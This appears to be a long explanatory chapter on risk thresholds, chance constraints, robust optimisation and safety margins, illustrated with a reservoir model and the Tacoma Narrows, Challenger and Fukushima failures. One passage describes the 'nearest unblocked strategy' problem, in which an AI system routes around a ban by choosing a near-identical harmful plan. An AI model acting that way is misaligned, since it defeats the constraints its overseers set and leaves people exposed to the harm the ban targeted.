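Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, sets out to prove which kinds of absolutism can cope with risk. One kind judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without looking at the alternatives. If such a theory permits some risks and forbids others, it must contain a threshold of some sort, though this could apply to the expected harm, say, and not the probability. Small permitted risks can then add up to a forbidden total, so the theory gives different verdicts on the same conduct depending on whether one describes it as many acts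 or as one. (The proof assumes that the moral value of one feature of an act never depends on what other features it has.)

Such a theory also gives no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold. Suppose a fault at the dam leaves the operator with two options, one with a 6 per cent risk of overflow and the other with a 60 per cent risk. A 5 per cent threshold forbids both, although the operator should obviously take the first.

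Theories that compare the available acts can avoid both faults. Strict priority avoids them by always requiring the act with the smallest risk, but the slightest gain in safety then outweighs everything else. Lee-Stronach's other candidate keeps the ordinary calculation of expected value but caps the total value of good consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of saved lives can then justify certainly killing an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of killing one.

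A ceiling on the value placed on revenue would deal with the case where the price of water rises tenfold and the operator fills the reservoir to the brim. If revenue counts for at most 1 and a breach counts for minus 100, no price can justify raising the probability of a breach by more than 1 percentage point. Smaller gains justify only smaller risks, so the acceptable risk doesn't jump at a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions some drawbacks, including extreme caution once the value is close to its ceiling.

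One also has to explain why a benefit should count for less because other people have benefited too. Drawing on Immanuel Kant and Frances Kamm, Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong to achieve it. Happiness gained by torturing a child has little or no moral value. This seems a good reason to discount benefits that a wrong has produced, but a weaker one when the act was only risky and nobody was harmed.

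Agglomeration is still a problem in practice. If the ceiling applies to the running total of benefits, a second act adds less value than the first, so whether it is allowed can depend on what the agent has already done. Jurors with different histories would again need different standards of proof. If the ceiling applies to each act separately, an operator can perform a thousand acts, each with a risk just under the maximum.

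Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends strict priority in another way. As Martin Smith describes the proposal, the decision maker ignores any outcome whose probability is below a small cut-off and applies strict priority to the rest, which makes the drive to buy painkillers acceptable. The cut-off can vary with the stakes and the time available.

Smith develops a version of this idea and shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a huge pile of painkillers includes one poisoned pill, and the chance of picking it is one in 100 million. If the cut-off for ignoring a risk is two in 100 million, you may give your friend a pill from the pile. With ten poisoned pills, the total risk is five times the cut-off, but if picking each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each one is still improbable enough to ignore. An engineer could dismiss the risk of an overflow in the same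 way, by listing surges of 15.00 to 15.01 m, 15.01 to 15.02 m and so on as separate outcomes. Smith therefore bases the cut-off on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

Huemer would give up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to occur has a large but finite weight W, one that occurs with probability p has weight pW. This is the same as the penalty λp with λ = W, so a large enough gain outweighs it.

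### Chance constraints and risk budgets

Engineers often accept the threshold and choose its value openly. A chance constraint limits the probability of a breach to a stated maximum, ε:

maximise f(x) subject to P(g(x, m) > 0) ≤ ε.

For the reservoir, setting ε at 1 per cent under model A gives the same 85.35 m as before.

How a chance constraint handles agglomeration depends on what ε covers. An individual chance constraint limits each risk separately, for example by allowing a 1 per cent chance of overflow in each flood, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability of at least one violation across all of them, for example over the life of the dam. At 85.35 m the individual constraint holds, but if floods are independent, the chance of at least one overflow is 9.6 per cent over ten floods and 63 per cent over a hundred. Someone told that the risk is "1 per cent" could easily take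 that to mean the total risk.

To satisfy a joint constraint, the operator can divide the total permitted risk among the separate occasions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. So if the limits for the separate occasions add up to ε, the total risk is at most ε. The levels below come from dividing a total of 1 per cent equally under model A.

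| Floods covered by the 1 per cent total | Risk allowed per flood | Highest water level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 85.35 m |
| 10 | 0.1% | 83.82 m |
| 100 | 0.01% | 82.56 m |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 81.47 m |

Making the allowance a thousand times smaller means giving up less than 4 m of stored water. A dam operator can therefore work within the kind of accumulated limit that would close the courts, which cannot make their evidence a thousand times stronger by giving up a little of something else. But the reduction is this small because the model uses a bell curve, where very large surges are extremely rare. With a model that made them more common, the levels in the table would be much lower. The last row also relies on the size of a surge that one flood in 100,000 exceeds, and nobody has records long enough to measure it.

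Adding up the risks can be too cautious. If ten dams each have a 0.1 per cent risk of overflowing, but would all overflow only in the same storm, the risk that any of them overflows is 0.1 per cent, not 1 per cent.

The shares need not be equal either. Suppose two reservoirs both follow model A and share a total of 1 per cent, but a metre of water earns 1 at the first and 10 at the second. With equal shares, both water levels are 84.85 m. Revenue is highest when a little extra risk adds the same revenue at either dam, which happens when the first gets about 0.07 per cent and the second about 0.93 per cent. The levels are then about 83.6 m and 85.3 m, and total revenue rises by about 3, from 933. This gain of about a third of one per cent leaves the town below the second dam with about thirteen times the risk of the other town.

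The joint constraint treats the two divisions of risk as equally good, but the people in the second town may disagree. A principle from Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, would give them grounds to object. He accepts exposing a person to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. An engineer could respect this by adding a separate limit for each town. That resembles the proposal of Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, but it also limits the total risk, which would rule out destroying a city at random.

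### Replacing the probability with samples

In a system more complicated than the reservoir, it may be impractical to calculate the exact probability of a breach. In the scenario method, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, the engineer instead draws N cases at random and finds the best plan that stays within the limit in all of them.

For the reservoir, this means recording N surges and leaving room for the largest. The plan carries a risk above 1 per cent only if every recorded surge fell below the top 1 per cent. Each surge has a 0.99 chance of doing so, so the chance that all N do is 0.99 to the power N, which is just under one in a million for 1,375 surges. If the surges come from model A, the largest of them is typically about 16.6 m, which gives a level of about 83.4 m. The operator stores roughly 2 m less than if they had known the distribution exactly.

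The method extends to any convex problem, which is roughly one where the objective has no separate peaks and any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. With d decision variables, it is enough to sample about

N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

cases, where β is the chance of drawing an unlucky sample that leads to a plan with a risk above ε. For ε = 0.01, β = one in a million and d = 10, N is 200 × (13.82 + 10), or about 4,763. The formula is cautious. For the reservoir, where d is 1, it asks for about 2,963 floods, more than twice as many as necessary.

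The number of decisions matters because, in a convex problem, at most d of the sampled cases determine the best plan, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The number of uncertain quantities doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of cases is enough whether each one describes the weather at one site or at a thousand. Raising confidence by making β a thousand times smaller adds only about 1,400 cases when ε is 0.01. Halving ε doubles the number of cases.

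The engineer doesn't need a formula for the probabilities, but the samples must be independent draws from the true process, m\*. If they come from a simulator, the guarantee holds only for the simulator. An operator who generates 1,375 surges from model A gets a plan near 83.4 m, which overflows in about three floods out of four under model B. Drawing more surges from A would only make the answer about A more exact. Recording 1,375 real floods at one a year would take more than thirteen centuries, and the process would probably change in the meantime.

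### When information has a negative value

R. A. Blau pointed out in 1974 that a chance constraint can make a decision maker prefer to have less information, even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the maximum permitted risk of breaching a limit is 10 per cent. One act costs 1 and breaches the limit only in a bad state of the world, which has a probability of 10 per cent. Another act costs 11 and never breaches the limit.

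Without further information, the cheap act has exactly a 10 per cent risk of a breach, which the constraint allows, so the cost is 1. Now suppose a perfect forecast will reveal the state before the decision. Nine times in ten the state is good and the cheap act is safe. One time in ten the state is bad and the cheap act is certain to cause a breach, so the decision maker has to take the expensive act, which costs 11. The forecast therefore raises the expected cost from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, and a decision maker who cares only about cost and the constraint would pay up to 1 not to receive it.

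The forecast has reduced the risk of a breach from 10 per cent to zero. The calculation leaves out this benefit, because a chance constraint treats a risk at the permitted maximum the same as no risk. In an organisation, this could discourage people from inspecting a dam or looking for snow in the hills, since what they find can only restrict a plan they already have permission to carry out.

One way to remove the paradox is to apply the 10 per cent limit to the whole policy, averaged over everything the forecast might reveal. The decision maker may then take the cheap act in both states, at a cost of 1, and the forecast does no harm. But in the bad state they take it knowing that a breach is certain, and defend it because the state was unlikely beforehand. A rule that permits a forbidden water level on the toss of a coin has the same fault.

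Learning can also leave no permitted action. Suppose the reservoir operator must keep the water level at 80 m or above to supply the town, and puts the probability of model B at 0.5 per cent. Taking both models into account, the highest level that meets the 1 per cent risk limit is about 84.9 m, so the operator can satisfy both requirements. Then the operator learns that B is true. The limit now requires a level of 77.35 m or less, which would leave the town short of water, so no level satisfies both. Before the operator learned this, the limit allowed a plan that floods the town about 93 per cent of the time under B, because B was unlikely.

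Climate targets have the same structure. A government might look for the cheapest path of emissions that keeps global warming below 2 °C with a probability of at least two thirds. Whether a path qualifies depends on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, which scientists know only roughly. If research later shows that the response is near the top of the current range, there may be no path left that meets the target with the required probability. Even if one exists, it may be so expensive that doing the research raises the expected cost of meeting the target. By this measure, governments could do better by not learning about the climate, which is absurd.

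### Putting a price on the remaining risk

Climate economists responded by developing cost-risk analysis, which replaces the chance constraint with a penalty for the risk of missing the target. They set the penalty so that, given present knowledge, the best plan is the same as under the original constraint. They then keep the penalty fixed as knowledge changes.

In Blau's example, suppose the penalty is 50 for a breach that is certain to happen. Without a forecast, the cheap act costs 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, which is less than the expensive act's 11. With a forecast, the decision maker takes the cheap act in the good state and the expensive act in the bad one, at an expected cost of 2 with no penalty. The forecast is now worth 4. Free information never has a negative value under this approach, because the decision maker can always ignore it and do as well on average as before.

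In the reservoir example, the constraint and the penalty can lead to different water levels once the operator learns more about the surge. Under model A, a 1 per cent constraint and a penalty of 75 give the same level. If the standard deviation of the surge turns out to be 4 m, the fixed penalty lets the risk rise to 2.2 per cent, as before, while the constraint lowers the water to 80.7 m and keeps the risk at 1 per cent. If it turns out to be 1 m, the constraint allows 87.7 m, again at 1 per cent, while the penalty gives 87.4 m and a risk of about 0.5 per cent. The penalty results in a lower risk when a small drop in the water level is enough to reduce it, and a higher risk when a larger drop is needed. That is reasonable if the 1 per cent was only a rough way of expressing how much the operator minds a flood. But if the operator promised the town that the risk would stay within 1 per cent,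 using the penalty breaks that promise when the standard deviation is 4 m.

The penalty also identifies a best plan when no plan satisfies the constraint. If B is true and the town needs at least 80 m, that plan is to store exactly 80 m and accept a 16 per cent risk of overflow. A lexical rule that selects the safest plan when none meets the threshold would lead to the same choice.

Cost-risk analysis avoids Blau's paradox by putting the objective and the limit back on one scale. If the penalty in his example is below 10, a decision maker who knows that the bad state has occurred still takes the cheap act, because the penalty for a certain breach is less than the cost of preventing it.

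## How optimisation seeks out the errors in a constraint

A chance constraint or a penalty sets how much risk the operator will accept, but the operator still has to calculate the risk with a model. An error in that model usually does more harm to an optimised plan than to a plan chosen for some other reason, because the optimiser picks the most profitable plan that passes the risk test. If the model underestimates the risk of some plans, they can pass when they should fail, and the optimiser will choose one of them if it is more profitable than the plans that rightly pass, even though it isn't looking for errors.

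### The best plan is usually at the edge

When more of something always earns more, the best permitted plan takes as much as the limit allows. The limit then binds, meaning that g(x, m) is exactly zero and the plan has no safety margin. This happened at 90 m when the reservoir operator planned on the average surge. Every level between 0 and 90 m passes the same test, but under model A, where the surge averages 10 m, a level picked at random from that range overflows in about 0.9 per cent of floods, compared with 50 per cent for the 90 m level.

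Whenever the system's estimate of a binding limit is as likely to be too high as too low, the plan breaches that limit half the time, whatever the size of the error. Better measurements make the typical breach smaller but no rarer, so they help only if a small breach does less damage than a large one.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in linear programs, where the objective is a weighted sum of the decision variables and each constraint limits such a sum. If the feasible set has a corner and a best plan exists, at least one corner is a best plan. At a corner, at least as many constraints bind as there are variables. Some of these are exact, such as a rule that a quantity cannot be negative, but others may contain measured numbers. If ten binding constraints carry independent, symmetric errors, each has a one-half chance of holding, and the chance that all ten hold is 1 in 1,024.

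### Ninety linear programs and small errors

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how small errors in the data affect solutions to 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection used for testing optimisation software. The problems don't mark which numbers are exact, so the researchers had to guess, using a rule they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002). They treated every coefficient in an equality as exact, along with any coefficient in an inequality that was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They treated the rest as uncertain, because a number like −8.598819 probably came from a measurement or a forecast. They solved each problem with the numbers as given, then changed the uncertain ones slightly and checked whether the original solution still satisfied the constraints.

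Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's main example is PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4, and the optimal solution meets this requirement exactly. They assumed that the uncertain coefficients were accurate to within 0.1 per cent. In the worst case, errors of that size leave the sum about 105 short, which is 450 per cent of the required amount.

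The worst case requires every error to be in the most harmful direction, so they also drew 1,000 sets of random errors, varying each coefficient independently and uniformly within 0.1 per cent. The solution broke the constraint in half of the draws, as expected when a binding constraint has symmetric errors. In 18 per cent of the draws, the shortfall was more than 150 per cent of the required amount. The mean violation was 125 per cent, but the printed coefficients imply that this average covers only the draws that broke the constraint. Counting the others as zero would halve it.

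*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) prints the coefficients and solution in full, and they show why such large shortfalls occur. One term of the sum contributes about 104,958, and seven uncertain terms together subtract about 104,935, which leaves roughly the required 23.4. A 0.1 per cent error in the same direction in all seven would change the sum by about 105, more than four times that remainder.

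For the collection as a whole, they used errors ten times smaller, of 0.01 per cent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution broke some constraint by more than 50 per cent of the number on its right-hand side, and in six of the 13 by more than 100 per cent. The largest violation, again in PILOT4, was 210,000 per cent. This must have been in a different constraint, because errors of 0.01 per cent can make constraint 372 fall short by at most 45 per cent. (The 2002 account gives 0.01 per cent as the error for constraint 372 too, but this looks like a misprint, as the coefficients produce a 450 per cent shortfall only at 0.1 per cent.)

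Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed robust solutions, which satisfy the constraints for every error up to a chosen size. With errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the robust solutions were never more than 1 per cent worse on the objective than the original solutions, some of which failed badly. The optimiser chose the original solutions for that small gain because both kinds satisfy every constraint when the numbers are exactly as stated.

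According to MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, part of the documentation for a commercial optimisation program, there is generally no obvious small change to the original plan that would fix the problem, and sometimes the whole plan needs a different structure.

Robust solutions can also perform much worse on the objective. Roos and den Hertog (2018) report in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* that when the errors in the NETLIB problems could be as large as 1 per cent, 27 of the 90 original solutions severely broke a constraint, and some robust solutions were up to 10 per cent worse. In extreme cases no robust solution exists.

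An antenna design in the 2002 paper shows the same fragility and a greater loss of performance from guarding against it. The task was to set the weights of 40 ring-shaped elements so that a measure of the antenna's response stayed between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as close as possible to zero in the others. Without errors in the weights, the optimal design kept the unwanted response to 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the largest unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536 across 100 trials, and the response in the wanted directions missed its permitted range by as much as 1,338. Two robust designs withstood these errors, with unwanted responses of about 0.065 and 0.11, roughly four and six times the optimal design's response without errors.

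Another example in the paper is a cantilever arm made of thin bars, designed to be as rigid as possible under one particular load for a given total weight. A stray load one hundredth as large, in a direction the designer hadn't considered, made the arm 17 times more compliant (compliance measures how much it gives way). One would expect this from an optimiser that uses the whole weight allowance to resist the load in its model, since a bar that helps only against other loads adds weight with no benefit in that model. A robust design was only 0.24 per cent more compliant under the intended load.

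The NETLIB results don't measure how often real plans fail. The errors were simulated, the division into exact and uncertain numbers was a guess, and a collection for testing software may contain more awkward problems than a typical company faces. In 77 of the 90 problems, errors of 0.01 per cent caused no violation above 50 per cent. But nobody could have identified the other 13 from their solutions' scores.

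### Choosing among mistaken estimates

An optimiser can also exceed a limit by comparing many plans, each with its own error. Suppose 20 lucrative plans each exceed the limit by one unit, and the optimiser estimates each plan's position with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit. A plan looks safe if its error is more than one unit in the favourable direction, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that the optimiser correctly rejects all 20 is 0.84²⁰, or about 3 per cent. At least one therefore looks safe about 97 per cent of the time, and the optimiser chooses it because it is lucrative.

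| Unsafe plans considered | At least one looks safe, error of 1 unit | At least one looks safe, error of half a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 90% |

Halving the test's error makes it seven times less likely to pass a given unsafe plan, but searching more plans can cancel the improvement. With 200 plans, the more accurate test still passes at least one unsafe plan 99 per cent of the time. An organisation that buys a faster optimiser without improving its safety test can therefore have more breaches.

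Choosing at random among the plans that pass would be much safer. Suppose there are also 80 less profitable plans, each three units inside the limit. Nearly all of these pass, along with about three of the 20 unsafe ones. With the same test accuracy, a random choice leads to a breach about 4 per cent of the time, while choosing the most profitable plan that passes leads to one 97 per cent of the time.

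*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related effect in decision analysis. In one example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects a value of 0.85 on average but gets zero.

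With constraints, the curse doesn't require any error in the objective. The 20 lucrative plans may earn exactly what the system predicts, but the system is wrong about which plans are allowed, so the result is a breach rather than a disappointing profit. Checking past profits against forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". A similar paper appeared a year after theirs, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of its co-authors, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Roughly, this means working out how a group of options is spread and pulling each option's estimate towards the group average. Suppose the lucrative plans exceed the limit by one unit on average, with a standard deviation of one, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard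 deviation of one. A plan that appears to be half a unit inside the limit is then, on the best estimate, a quarter of a unit outside it, and has a 64 per cent chance of breaching it.

This works only if the assumed average and spread are about right. If the system assumed the plans were on average one unit inside the limit, the same measurement would imply a 14 per cent chance of a breach. These assumptions are part of the world model too, and for a new kind of plan there may be no past cases from which to estimate the average and spread.

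### Blocking one route leaves the next

Now suppose that the system measures everything accurately, but the limit covers only one way of causing the harm. The reservoir operator wants never to flood the town, and writes this as a limit on overflow at the main dam. The most profitable way to store more water would break that limit, so the optimiser chooses the next best plan, which keeps the extra water behind an old embankment upstream. This plan satisfies the limit, even though the same town would flood if the embankment burst.

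Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. In his account, programmers notice that a system's best plan is harmful and add a penalty or ban to exclude it. The objective has not changed, so the system tends to choose a very similar plan that falls just outside the wording of the ban. For example, if a system meant to make people happy is forbidden to give them one euphoric drug, a similar drug may be its next best option.

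Banning a harmful plan may barely reduce the optimiser's revenue. Suppose overfilling the main reservoir earns 95, using the embankment earns 94, and the best safe plan earns 85. If the first plan is banned, the optimiser switches to the embankment, which lowers revenue by 1 and still endangers the town. In general, the optimiser will keep choosing harmful plans until the bans cover every one that earns more than the best safe plan.

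A long list of bans can protect less than it appears to. Suppose the ten most profitable of 1,000 plans are harmful, and nine of the ten are banned. The chance that a randomly chosen plan is harmful falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But an optimiser seeking profit would still choose a harmful plan, because the one left is more profitable than any harmless plan.

Bans work when a plan's harm has little to do with its profitability. If a contractor's cheapest paint contains lead, banning lead paint will probably lead the contractor to a safe one. At the dam, the stored water creates both the revenue and the danger, so plans that earn nearly as much as a banned plan are likely to be nearly as dangerous.

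The limit "never flood the town" would in principle cover the embankment, but the plan would still pass if the world model did not include any way for an embankment to burst.

### When the effect is weak

An error in a constraint matters less if the best plan stays far from the limit. Suppose demand for water is so low that revenue peaks at a level of 60 m, which leaves the operator 40 m to spare. Even under model B, where the average surge is 18 m, an overflow would take a surge 11 standard deviations above the average. The operator could leave snowmelt out of the model and the town would be no worse off in practice.

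Selection matters less when there are few plans to choose from or when the unsafe ones are far over the limit. If the 20 lucrative plans exceeded the limit by four units instead of one, with the same errors, the chance that any of them looked safe would be about 0.06 per cent. Similarly, the curse on values causes less disappointment as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures for expected disappointment because of an error in their simulation, but this pattern remained.

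Errors that all the plans share also weaken selection. If one faulty gauge shifts all 20 estimates by the same amount, either all the plans look safe or none do, and the chance of a mistake stays at 16 per cent however many plans the optimiser considers. If half the error variance is shared and half is independent, the chance is about 65 per cent. Similarly, when ten binding constraints share one symmetric error that affects them all in the same direction, the chance of at least one breach is 50 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent when the errors are independent.

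An error that affects every plan equally still matters for a plan at the limit of the constraint. If the operator leaves out the snow, the model underestimates the average surge by 8 m at every water level, so the error doesn't change how the levels compare. A level of 60 m leaves enough room for the extra surge, but the optimiser has chosen the highest level that passed the test, which leaves too little.

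## Safety margins and what they do not cover

An optimiser tends to push a plan to the limit of what its model permits, so one remedy is to set a stricter limit. The safety margin is the gap between this stricter limit and the point at which the model predicts a breach. When the reservoir operator planned for the average surge of 10 m without a margin, the best level was 90 m. A 5 m margin changes the limit from x + 10 ≤ 100 to x + 10 ≤ 95, which lowers the best level to 85 m.

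### Margins, factors and the reliability index

A safety margin is an amount that one adds, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. Structural engineers more often use a multiplier called a safety factor, which is the largest load a structure can bear divided by the largest load they expect. A bridge with a factor of 2 should hold twice the heaviest expected load. At 85 m the reservoir has room for a surge of 15 m and the average surge is 10 m, so its factor is 1.5. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of "safety factor" dates from 1858 (Hansson 2006, *Safe Design*).

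Neither number fixes the risk of failure, because that also depends on how much the load and the capacity vary. The reliability index, β, takes the variation into account:

β = (mean capacity − mean load) / (standard deviation of the difference).

If capacity and load vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If both are also normally distributed, the probability of failure is the chance that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean. The three structures below all have a mean capacity of 150 and a mean load of 100, so each has a safety factor of 1.5 and a margin of 50.

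| Standard deviation of capacity | Standard deviation of load | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 5 | 5.55 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 15 | 10 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 25 | 1.41 | 8% |

Vrouwenvelder's *Reliability based structural design* (2014) suggests 10 to the power −β as a first estimate of the risk when β is between 1 and 4. This gives 0.17 per cent for the middle row and 3.9 per cent for the bottom one, which is the right order of magnitude.

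The figure of one in 70 million is much less reliable than the other two because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve. Hansson points out that engineers often have too few measurements of a material to choose between similar distributions, such as the gamma and the lognormal, which nearly agree in the middle but can differ greatly in the tails. Suppose the reservoir's surge has model A's mean of 10 m and standard deviation of 2 m but follows a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, instead of a normal one. The chance of a surge above 12 m falls only from 16 to 15 per cent, but the chance of one above 20 m rises from about one in 3.5 million to one in 6,300. A few dozen recorded floods could easily be too few to show which curve was right.

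Elishakoff reviews ways of estimating safety factors without assuming a particular shape of distribution. If an engineer knows only the means and standard deviations, the tightest upper bound on the probability of failure is 1/(1 + β²), a result known as Cantelli's inequality. For the top row of the table, this bound is 3.1 per cent. Nearly all of the difference between 3.1 per cent and one in 70 million comes from assuming a bell curve.

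### Five metres at the reservoir

At 85 m the reservoir's index under model A is 5/2 = 2.5, and 0.6 per cent of floods overflow the dam. If snowmelt arrives with the rain, as in model B, the average surge is 18 m, which is more than the 15 m of room. The index falls to −1.5, and 93 per cent of floods overflow.

To cut the risk under B to 0.6 per cent, the operator would have to keep the water at 77 m, a margin of 13 m over A's average surge. An operator who sized the margin by the variation within A would not choose 13 m, because under A only about one flood in 25 billion brings a surge above 23 m. More records of floods caused by rain alone would make the operator more confident that 5 m was enough. A margin that widens whenever predictions prove wrong would account for snowmelt only after a flood had revealed it.

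The 5 m margin is too small for B, but it applies to the right quantity, because lowering the water in the reservoir does protect the town from a bigger surge. If the danger were the old embankment upstream, the town would still flood when the embankment burst, even if the operator kept the main reservoir 13 m or 30 m lower. After a real accident, it helps to ask whether the margin was too small or applied to the wrong quantity, because a larger margin would have prevented only the first kind of accident.

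### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, collapsed on 7 November 1940, the year it opened. The wind that morning was about 40 miles per hour. The deck had been rising and falling in waves, as it often had since it was built, but then it began to twist, tilting up to 45 degrees one way and then the other. Soon after eleven o'clock, most of the main span fell into Puget Sound.

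Griggs (2022) reprints the conclusions of the federal inquiry (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. The three engineers found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, or steady pushes, that designers usually considered, including wind. It failed because the wind set off oscillations in a deck that was extraordinarily flexible and could do little to absorb them. The engineers concluded that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones.

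The margin was on static wind load, which was the wrong quantity. The designers could have doubled that load in their calculations and still not have checked whether the deck would twist itself apart. The extra steel might have helped, but only if it made the deck much heavier or stiffer against twisting.

Other long suspension bridges seem to have had this kind of accidental protection, because they were wider, deeper and heavier. Wind had destroyed much lighter and shorter bridges, but the inquiry found that nobody had realised it could do the same to one this large. The designer, Leon Moisseiff, had taken deflection theory, a method of calculating how cables and deck share a load, further than any engineer before him. The result was a narrow, shallow, light deck and a bridge far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge. Clark Eldridge, another engineer on the project, recalled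 assurances that solid girders would be cheaper than the usual trusses. An optimiser given the same theory would have made similar savings, because in the theory weight and depth mattered only for their effect on static loads. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the deck that let the wind through. Griggs remarks that, apart from the gratings, it resembles bridges built before deflection theory.

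The inquiry didn't settle exactly how the wind brought the bridge down. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* treats the inquiry's explanation, the random action of turbulent wind, as a partial answer. Engineers have since proposed other mechanisms, including torsional flutter, in which the wind and the bridge's twisting reinforce each other. According to Griggs, the span's length, shallow depth, narrow width and light weight contributed under all the theories. So engineers could restore a margin of depth and weight without knowing the exact mechanism, although they first had to learn that static strength was not enough.

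### The Challenger O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. In January 1986 a seal failed during the launch of Challenger, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and in an appendix to its report he objected to how officials had used the term "safety factor".

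On an earlier Shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks one third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the reserve is meant for unexpected loads and hidden flaws and the beam cracked without either. The O-rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the designers had not accounted for.

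A factor of three was doubtful even as a margin on erosion. NASA had a mathematical model that predicted the depth of erosion from the heat of the gas, but its formula came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the value on the curve, so a ring could lose two thirds of its radius when the model predicted one third. That would cut the factor from 3 to 1.5. Feynman found similar uncertainty in the formula's other constants. Nobody could predict the strength of the gas stream either, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty protecting the joint.

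The claimed safety factor of three also covered only the depth of erosion, which was at most one of the quantities that mattered. On some flights gas had blown past a ring (blow-by), and Feynman took this as evidence that a ring could fail with little or no erosion. Doubling the ring's thickness would have raised the claimed factor to six if the erosion stayed the same depth, but it would not have shown that the ring sealed the joint.

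### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and disabled the cooling of its reactors. The plant's licence was based on a maximum tsunami height of 3.122 m above the local reference level, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at a port 50 km away. The seawater pumps were at 4 m and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 m, which looked like a generous margin.

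*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the later estimates of tsunami height at the plant. In 2002 the plant's operator, TEPCO, used a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to run 145 simulations of possible earthquakes, which raised the estimate to 5.7 m. Better data on the seabed and tides raised it to 6.1 m in 2009, and TEPCO raised pump equipment in response. The method allowed for uncertainty by varying features of each fault, such as its position, depth and angle. But it used only sources based on historical tsunamis, and none of these lay in the stretch of the Japan Trench directly opposite the plant, where there was no record of a large earthquake.

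TEPCO also modelled an earthquake source that the standard method left out. A government body for earthquake research had proposed that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and in 2008 TEPCO calculated the tsunami that one opposite the plant would cause. The calculated water level was up to 15.7 m at the southern end of the site. The 2011 tsunami flooded the plant to about 15.5 m. The close match is partly luck, since the real earthquake was much larger than the modelled one, but the calculation showed that the water could reach the main buildings. TEPCO asked for a review of the possible sources and took no interim measures against a tsunami of that height.

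Here the margin was on the right quantity but was too small because the model left out a source, much as the reservoir model leaves out snowmelt. None of the 145 simulations included that source, so they could not reveal the gap. A larger margin would have worked even if the model had remained wrong. When the owners of the Onagawa plant, 120 km to the north, obtained their first permit in 1970, they assumed a tsunami of only 2 to 3 m. But the main part of that plant stood at 14.8 m, and the 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 m there.

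The IAEA contrasts the flood with the earthquake, whose shaking exceeded the reassessed design values at three of Fukushima Daiichi's units without seriously affecting the plant's safety. Japanese engineers used several methods to design for shaking and adopted the most cautious result. Flooding also leaves less room for error, because water slightly above the design level can enter buildings and disable much of the equipment at once, which the IAEA calls a cliff-edge effect. Saving money on a plant's height above the sea is therefore unwise, but the main reason for choosing 10 m was the cost of supplying cooling water to a higher site.

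The earthquake also lowered the ground by about 0.66 m before the water arrived, so the same event increased the load and reduced the capacity. The usual calculation of the reliability index treats load and capacity as independent. The drop was small compared with the height of the flood, but it could have determined whether the site flooded if the water had peaked closer to ground level.

### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

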